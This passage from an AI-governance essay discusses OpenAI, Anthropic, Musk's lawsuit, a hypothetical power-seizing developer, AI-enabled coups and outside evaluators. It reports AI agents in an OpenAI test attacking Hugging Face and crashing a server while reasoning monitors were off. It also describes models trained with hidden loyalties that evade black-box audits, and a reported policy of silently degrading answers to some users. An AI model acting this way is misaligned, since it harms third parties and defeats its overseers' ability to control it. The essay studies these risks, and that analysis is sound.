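- On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test, but advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed the tests three days later.
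- The tools that monitor an AI's written reasoning were not running on these tests.
- OpenAI realised that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack, about a week after it happened.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about this before the attack. Its members are part-time directors, and the critics found no public evidence that it has its own staff. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation. In August, OpenAI also slowed the training of its models and promised new safeguards, which must have cost it something. Under the agreement with the attorneys general, the directors may not consider profit in safety decisions like these, but outsiders can't easily check whether they did because so few of the committee's decisions are public.

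### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million, asked a federal court in California to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves. *Jury throws out Musk case against OpenAI* (Taha, 2026) reports that Musk wanted about $150 billion for OpenAI's nonprofit, the removal of both men and the company's return to nonprofit status.

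OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk had known this. Altman testified that Musk had accepted the idea of a for-profit company and had at first demanded 90% of it. By the time he sued, Musk owned a competing AI company, which gave him a commercial reason to want OpenAI weakened.

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was only advisory, but the judge said substantial evidence supported its finding, accepted it and dismissed his claims. Musk complained that she had given people a licence to loot charities as long as they kept quiet for a few years, and his lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The verdict did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promise, so neither side can fairly cite it as a ruling on the mission.

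AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) quotes Altman's trial testimony that the founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", however good that person's intentions. He also said that Musk's attempts to gain more control had worried him. If good intentions are not enough, the public can reasonably ask for more than the founders' word.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

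Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, made a more demanding promise than most. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, it pledged to pause development of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with them. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

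Anthropic's defence was that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The argument is serious, because a pause by one company does little good if its rivals take its place. Anthropic also committed to publishing plans for its safety work and regular reports on the risks of its models. And it changed the promise in public before breaking it, which let people object.

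Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, when it made the pledge to pause. Such a pledge is most useful when a company has a lot to lose by pausing, since otherwise it would pause anyway. Every developer can cite its rivals as a reason to continue, and if they all do, none of them stops. Anthropic could have promised to pause if its main competitors agreed to, which would have addressed its worry about being replaced and given them an offer to accept.

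If companies cannot be expected to stop on their own, it matters whether a government can stop them. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* criticises a leaked draft of a federal law that Anthropic was promoting in late 2026. Before the government could halt a model's training, the commerce secretary would have to approve the case personally, and officials would have to convince a court in Washington that the danger was imminent and that no milder measure would work. The order would expire after 45 days unless officials proved the whole case again. States would lose their power to halt a model over a catastrophic risk.

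Time limits and outside judges are sensible restraints on emergency powers, and a government that could shut down any AI company at will could easily abuse that power. But the draft would have made it difficult for anyone to stop every company at once. A company that has just given up its promise to stop by itself, on the grounds that it can't reasonably stop alone, particularly needs someone else who can do that.

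### Who can hold the companies to their word?

Lévesque concludes that all three companies ultimately "move to the beat of the market" whatever their legal structure. They need enormous sums to train and run their models. Anthropic's filing to go public, for example, shows an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

Her conclusion is probably right about the general direction, but three companies in the same market make a small sample, and nobody knows what OpenAI would have done without its nonprofit. The claim that the companies settle every conflict in favour of financial interest also goes too far if Kolter's committee did delay models. His evidence suggests that a special structure can help overseers win some disputes about timing, though they have not yet won one about who controls the company.

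Investors can already weaken these structures. At OpenAI, shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though without the nonprofit, the other shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any year. At Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026), a supermajority of investors can end the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The same article reports a warning that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to reopen the 2025 agreement if the company's structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price.

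In *Coming Soon*, a summary of her report, Lévesque (2026) expects going public to weaken the companies' incentives to put the mission first. It will also give outsiders some new tools, since listed companies must disclose more and activists can buy shares and press for changes. Securities law may help expose a broken promise, but it mostly protects people who lost money on their shares, and a company could harm the public while making its shareholders rich.

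In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents, as part of an inquiry into whether AI companies were putting consumers at risk. The inquiry concerns consumer protection law, which covers much less than a promise to benefit humanity does.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware have the most direct power over such a promise, but only at OpenAI, because it is the only developer controlled by a charity. They can take the nonprofit's directors to court for neglecting the mission, and are entitled to 21 days' notice of any deal that would reduce the nonprofit's rights. California's attorney general has also opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. Both attorneys general are elected, so they answer to the public, but only to voters in their own states.

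## Where the comparison with an AI developer holds and where it fails

An AI developer still needs permission to operate, money and workers, so officials, investors and staff can put pressure on it. The Bolshevik precedent matters most for a developer that no longer needs these groups. No such developer exists, so the best substitute is to imagine one, follow its decisions one at a time, and ask whether an honest company might have made each of them.

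### One developer, four decisions

A hypothetical company, Arden, has pledged that its most powerful AI will act on everyone's considered values, roughly as in coherent extrapolated volition. Its AI becomes better at AI research than its staff, each version helps build the next, and within months Arden has a decisive strategic advantage. Its leaders made the pledge sincerely and still mean it.

A rival is a few months behind, so Arden begins by postponing and will control the AI alone until the danger has passed. This is an emergency power, and the best justification for it comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *The Adolescence of Technology* argues that each generation of AI can help to build the next, so the leader's advantage may become very hard to close, and that an authoritarian country must not get there first. Arden could use this reasoning almost unchanged, although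 Amodei wants democracies to lead, not one company to hold power, and lists AI companies among the actors people should worry about.

The justification undermines itself, though, because Arden's lead can't be decisive while a rival is close enough to matter. Only Arden knows whether its lead is decisive. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a company's leaders might be able to hide how capable their internal systems are. Leaders can also use a nearby rival to justify keeping power for a long time. In *Extreme power concentration*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours imagines a future in which the US government merges the country's AI projects because China is catching up. When the president later tries to stop the two leading companies from merging, the project's own economic models predict that China would overtake the US,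 and he fails.

Next, Arden works out what people would want by its own method, without asking them. This is the vanguard's claim to superior knowledge, and acting on it is substitution. Arden can fairly reply that somebody has to choose a method, and that a referendum would only measure present opinions, some of which rest on mistakes. But the choice of method can decide the result. Suppose 60% of people want elected governments to take over the AI, and 40% want Arden to keep it and care twice as much:

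- counting people: 60 to 40 for elected governments
- counting strength of preference: 60 × 1 = 60 to 40 × 2 = 80, for Arden

Both methods are defensible, and Arden can see both answers before it picks one. *All Watched Over*, a July 2026 essay by someone who works on AI safety, objects to the whole approach. Amodei had suggested that AI systems might one day hand out resources according to what they think makes sense to reward. The essayist compares such an AI to a parent who looks after people and decides when to punish them, and considers it close to a benevolent dictator. The essayist argues that an AI's character, however good, cannot replace a democratic process.

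Arden then leaves out some groups it considers dangerous. The Bolsheviks did this to traders and priests in 1918, and Mao did it to anyone who resisted socialism. Arden's case is better than theirs at first. Hardly anyone would object to excluding people who want to release a plague, and a bargain that includes them may let them hold everyone else to ransom. But Arden also thinks people who want to take the AI away from it are dangerous, and the list can grow to include them without anyone noticing that its purpose has changed.

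A much milder real case shows how this can start. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* describes an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen its AI's answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Researchers complained, and Anthropic reversed it. Konwinski thinks the real mistake was to assume the decision was Anthropic's to make. That seems too strong, since a company may reasonably stop customers from copying its product, but secretly worsening their answers was hard to defend. Anthropic presumably reversed the policy partly because it cared what researchers and customers thought, and Arden would have less reason to care.

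Finally, some of Arden's staff object, and it dismisses them. The Bolshevik precedent is the ban on factions and the expulsions that followed. Arden justifies the dismissals by saying that anyone who talks to outsiders might leak the technology to the rival. In October 2026, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes their account. Companies do have secrets worth protecting, so an outsider who knows only that someone was fired cannot tell whether the company was protecting those secrets or getting rid of critics.

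All four decisions are therefore ambiguous, and outsiders need to look at how Arden carries them out:

| Decision | If Arden means to keep its word | If Arden is entrenching itself |
|---|---|---|
| Postponing | It names a date or a measurable condition, and someone else decides on any extension | It extends the delay itself, or finds a new rival when the old one falls behind |
| Working out what people want | It publishes the method before it has any results, and lets other teams run it | It changes the method in private, and never finds that people want Arden to have less power |
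| Excluding groups | It says what conduct leads to exclusion, tells the people concerned, and lets them appeal to an outside body | Critics and competitors start to appear on the list |
| Dismissing staff | An outside body hears their case, and they can speak freely afterwards | The people it dismisses are mostly those who spoke to overseers, and the rest go quiet |

One sign from the right-hand column is weak evidence. Suppose you think there is a 1 in 10 chance that a developer is entrenching itself, and that entrenchment makes each sign twice as likely. One sign raises the chance to 18%, and all four would raise it to 64% if they were independent. They aren't independent, because a real emergency could make an honest developer miss deadlines, keep secrets and sack people for leaks all at once. So 64% is too high, though nobody can say by how much. Outsiders would also need to start watching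 before Arden won, since it could refuse to let them in afterwards.

### Power that no longer needs people

The vanguards that seized power needed many people to follow orders, and the Soviet plotters of August 1991 failed because too few did.

In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, to explain why obedience matters so much. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so most want to be on the winning side. Coup plotters' main task is to convince everyone that they have already won. They take the radio station, announce that the generals support them, and hope that nobody contradicts them. A tenth of the army may be enough if the rest don't know what their comrades think. Plotters who succeed must still run the country, and Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that handed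 power back because so many parts of society were dissatisfied and would not cooperate.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this need for cooperation. They describe three dangers:

- **Open loyalty to one leader.** A head of state, as commander-in-chief, could insist that military robots obey his orders, and an army in a hurry might agree. Soldiers sometimes refuse illegal orders, but these machines would not.
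- **Hidden loyalty.** The head of an AI company could have its systems trained to serve him while they appeared to serve their buyers. Those systems could pass the loyalty on to later ones, which an army might eventually use.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people might keep for themselves an AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

Arden has no army, so it would probably have to rely on hidden loyalties or exclusive access.

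The coalition example of ruling insiders shows what this does to a leader's colleagues. With powers of 3, 4 and 5, no member had a majority and all three survived. Now suppose the strongest gets loyal machines worth 3:

- his power: 5 + 3 = 8
- the other two together: 3 + 4 = 7
- the new total: 8 + 7 = 15, so a majority is anything above 7.5

He has a majority by himself and can remove both of them.

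The other two could foresee this and remove the member with 5 before the machines arrive, while they still have 7 of the 12. But the member with 4 would then have more than half of the remaining 7 and could remove the member with 3. The weakest member loses either way, so he has no reason to help. Stalin took years to outgrow his allies, and they had several chances to stop him, but AI might shift the balance much faster.

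Davidson notes that would-be autocrats need an ideology their supporters can rally behind, which limits how openly they can grab power. The Bolsheviks' promises to the people helped them win that support. A ruler whose machines obeyed him whatever his ideology could drop such promises, and Forethought adds that he could replace even the allies who helped him take power. He might also use AI to protect his rule for as long as he liked.

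This is a forecast, and Forethought says all three dangers depend on AI much more advanced than what existed in 2025. Open and hidden loyalties also depend on governments and armies using such systems. But Davidson thinks a plotter would not need to automate a whole army, because it could be enough for 10% of the army's machines to obey the plotter if the other 90% did nothing in a crisis. If he and his co-authors are right, the historical record is too reassuring, because several rulers lost power when soldiers or officials stopped obeying them.

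### What Lenin had that a developer lacks

Other differences make a developer less dangerous than a revolutionary party. The Bolsheviks took over a collapsing state whose army was falling apart, and no court could stop them. Arden would start out among working courts, police forces and competitors. Amodei says that the main thing AI companies lack is "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state", so many of the steps towards an AI dictatorship would be illegal for them, or at least very suspicious. States can also act against real companies. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI will have to defend itself in court, and may have a good defence.

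But courts are slow, and Arden pulled ahead within months. Working institutions can help prevent a decisive strategic advantage, but they can do much less once someone has it. Institutions may also weaken beforehand. 80,000 Hours points out that governments now depend on citizens to work and pay taxes, and would have less reason to look after them if AI companies supplied most of the revenue. A government might also seize power itself, and Forethought lists heads of state and military officials alongside company leaders as likely culprits.

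Most developers also have no plan to remake society by force. Levitsky and Way think revolutionaries stayed in power largely because their radical policies provoked wars that left them with loyal armies. A company that sells software is much less likely to provoke such a war. This difference is somewhat reassuring, but AI could put millions of people out of work without any of them having voted for it, and Forethought expects that kind of upheaval to make coups more likely. An owner of military robots would also have a loyal army without fighting a war first.

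The most promising difference is that outsiders could inspect an AI before its owner has gained any power. The other socialist parties that negotiated with the Bolsheviks in November 1917 had no way to check what Lenin intended. Outsiders can't check a chief executive's intentions either, but they can test whether his AI follows its written instructions. They can put it in thousands of invented situations, including one in which he tells it to ignore a court, and see what it does. Its behaviour in a well-designed test might be a much better guide to its later conduct than a leader's good record before victory is to his.

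Inspecting an AI has two large problems. First, the AI may not show what it would really do. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), a study of deliberately altered models, suggests that audits without access to a model's internals can miss a hidden loyalty. Second, the owner can retrain the AI after the inspection. Forethought proposes taking a digital fingerprint of each finished model and keeping copies in several safe places, so that people can check whether anyone has altered it. This would expose tampering but not prevent it, and a developer that replaces its models every few months would have an innocent explanation for nearly every change.

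### Fear of concentrated power, and fear of spreading it

Someone who fears Arden might conclude that a government should take over all advanced AI, or that a more trustworthy company must beat Arden to it. Either way, one group takes charge to stop another from doing so. *All Watched Over* describes this as the belief that the "good guys must win", and notes that real threats have often been used to justify taking away people's freedom. There really were Soviet spies in America during the McCarthy era, for example, but the essayist thinks the loss of liberty was not worth it. The essay ends by comparing centralised AI to bloody revolutions, which often lead to authoritarian regimes. On this view, people who want power over AI to be widely spread may not be able to achieve that by concentrating it first.

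Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar reach a similar but more qualified conclusion about a single national AI project. Nobody outside it would understand the technology well enough to check its AI for hidden loyalties. Without competitors, it would have less reason to share its best systems. The army and the government would depend on one supplier, so one hidden flaw could affect both. But a single project would also end the race between companies, could spend more on safety, and might better protect the technology from theft. They recommend against a single project unless it is necessary to reduce other dangers. That is sensible advice, but governments that centralise power also claim that doing so is necessary.

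Giving everyone unrestricted access to the technology is not a safe alternative, because a small group might use it to design a disease or attack a power grid. Amodei thinks biology favours the attacker, because a disease spreads by itself while people have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment very quickly. Konwinski accepts that such dangers are real but thinks secrecy makes them harder to deal with, since many researchers looking for errors will find them faster. He proposes a research commons, funded with public and philanthropic money, where scientists could study the most advanced AI without joining a private company. He admits it could not match the largest companies' budgets.

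Forethought's answer is that access should depend on what the AI can do:

| What the AI is good at | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Strategy and planning | Usually the public, and otherwise a wide range of groups, including every political party |
| Hacking | People who protect critical systems first, and others later |
| AI research | The developer's employees and its auditors |
| Designing weapons | Few people, with several branches of government overseeing them |

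This seems better than choosing between one owner and everyone, and the coalition example shows why sharing works. If all three members each get machines worth 3, their powers become 6, 7 and 8. The two weaker members have 13 together, so the strongest no longer has a majority and all three survive again. But this protects only the three members, and the public is no better off unless one of them answers to it. It also matters who chooses the groups that get access. If Arden chose them, they might come to resemble the soviets at the end of 1918, when the ruling party was in effect appointing the members.

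### The safeguards and who had adopted them by late 2026

People have proposed four main kinds of safeguard, each aimed at a different way of keeping power:

| Safeguard | What it could stop | Main weakness | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on use | A leader who orders an AI to help him seize power | The leader may be able to change the rules | OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for their general-purpose models |
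| Audits for hidden loyalties | A developer that builds AI to serve its own leaders | Auditors need deep access and reliable methods | Early research, and one related study inside OpenAI |
| Access for several parties | One group that pulls far ahead of the rest | It can spread dangerous abilities | Some, through competition, but no agreed rule |
| Outside evaluators | False claims about safety, or about how close a rival is | They can report but not forbid | Small voluntary schemes at OpenAI and Anthropic |

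**Rules on use** set out what an AI must refuse to do. Forethought recommends that AI systems obey the law and refuse to help anyone bypass security or plant a hidden loyalty. It also recommends that several companies supply military AI, and that no single person command enough of it to stage a coup. But a coup is likely to begin with a constitutional crisis, in which two authorities each claim the law is on their side, and the law then gives an AI less guidance. Anthropic's rules, published in January 2026, forbid its models to help anyone seize illegitimate control of society, even if Anthropic asks. But they cover its general-purpose models and not all its specialised ones, and a company can rewrite its own rules.

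Amodei suggests rules for companies as well as for their AI. The companies could promise not to stockpile military hardware, not to let one person use huge amounts of computing power without accountability, and not to use their products for propaganda. Outsiders could check at least the first two promises, which makes those more useful than a promise to benefit humanity.

Audits for hidden loyalties would need access to an AI's internals, its training data and preferably the code that trained it. ITPro reports that Apollo Research, a group that tests AI for dangerous behaviour, will study whether OpenAI's models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions". That is valuable, but it addresses the opposite danger from Arden's, because a model secretly loyal to its company's chief executive might carry out his intentions perfectly. The same techniques could help find both problems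 if somebody asks the auditors to look for both.

**Several parties have access** to AI systems today mainly because companies compete and sell their products. No agreement requires the companies to share their most capable systems with anyone, and none of their September 2026 commitments to the US government covered this. Competition could shrink quickly if one company automated its research first, so this safeguard may be weakest when people most need it.

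**Outside evaluators** have made the most progress. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes one page of voluntary commitments to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and board oversight. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that it sets up no common, government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Each company can therefore choose who examines it and how.

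Amodei and Altman had already promised more than this. In September both pledged to let evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the access an employee has. On 16 November OpenAI announced its first four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms are narrower than the pledge:

- Apollo has four months. OpenAI can withhold information from it to protect security or intellectual property, and chooses which staff it may talk to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral observer.
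- In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the group says it will spend six weeks on site, reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.
- No assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages, the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, probably gives the fairest verdict. He welcomes OpenAI's voluntary decision to admit credible evaluators, but says the scheme does not meet Altman's September commitment.

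Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group and that Anthropic will pay for the work. Several evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

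Evaluators' right to publish their findings matters as much as their access. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which cites unnamed people, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over evaluators' publications in early October, although both had promised them editorial independence. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it kept the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information, not approve whole reports.

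Evaluators also lack good methods. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who says it is very difficult to know whether test results apply outside the settings tested. After the attack on Hugging Face, outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. If evaluators come to depend on AI from the company they are examining, a hidden loyalty in that AI could mislead them too.

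A leader bent on seizing power could remove many of these safeguards. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar reply that most people who might seize power are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. They also argue that everyone has a reason to agree to limits while nobody knows who will win. Both points fit the earlier finding that past rulers who gave up power had usually accepted votes or limits before they knew they would lose. But a company has less reason to agree to limits once it thinks it is winning.

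None of the evaluators at OpenAI or Anthropic can order a company to stop. Their reports protect the public only if a court, a regulator, a board or the staff can act on them. The Accord created no such power, but a federal task force that Trump announced in October must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.
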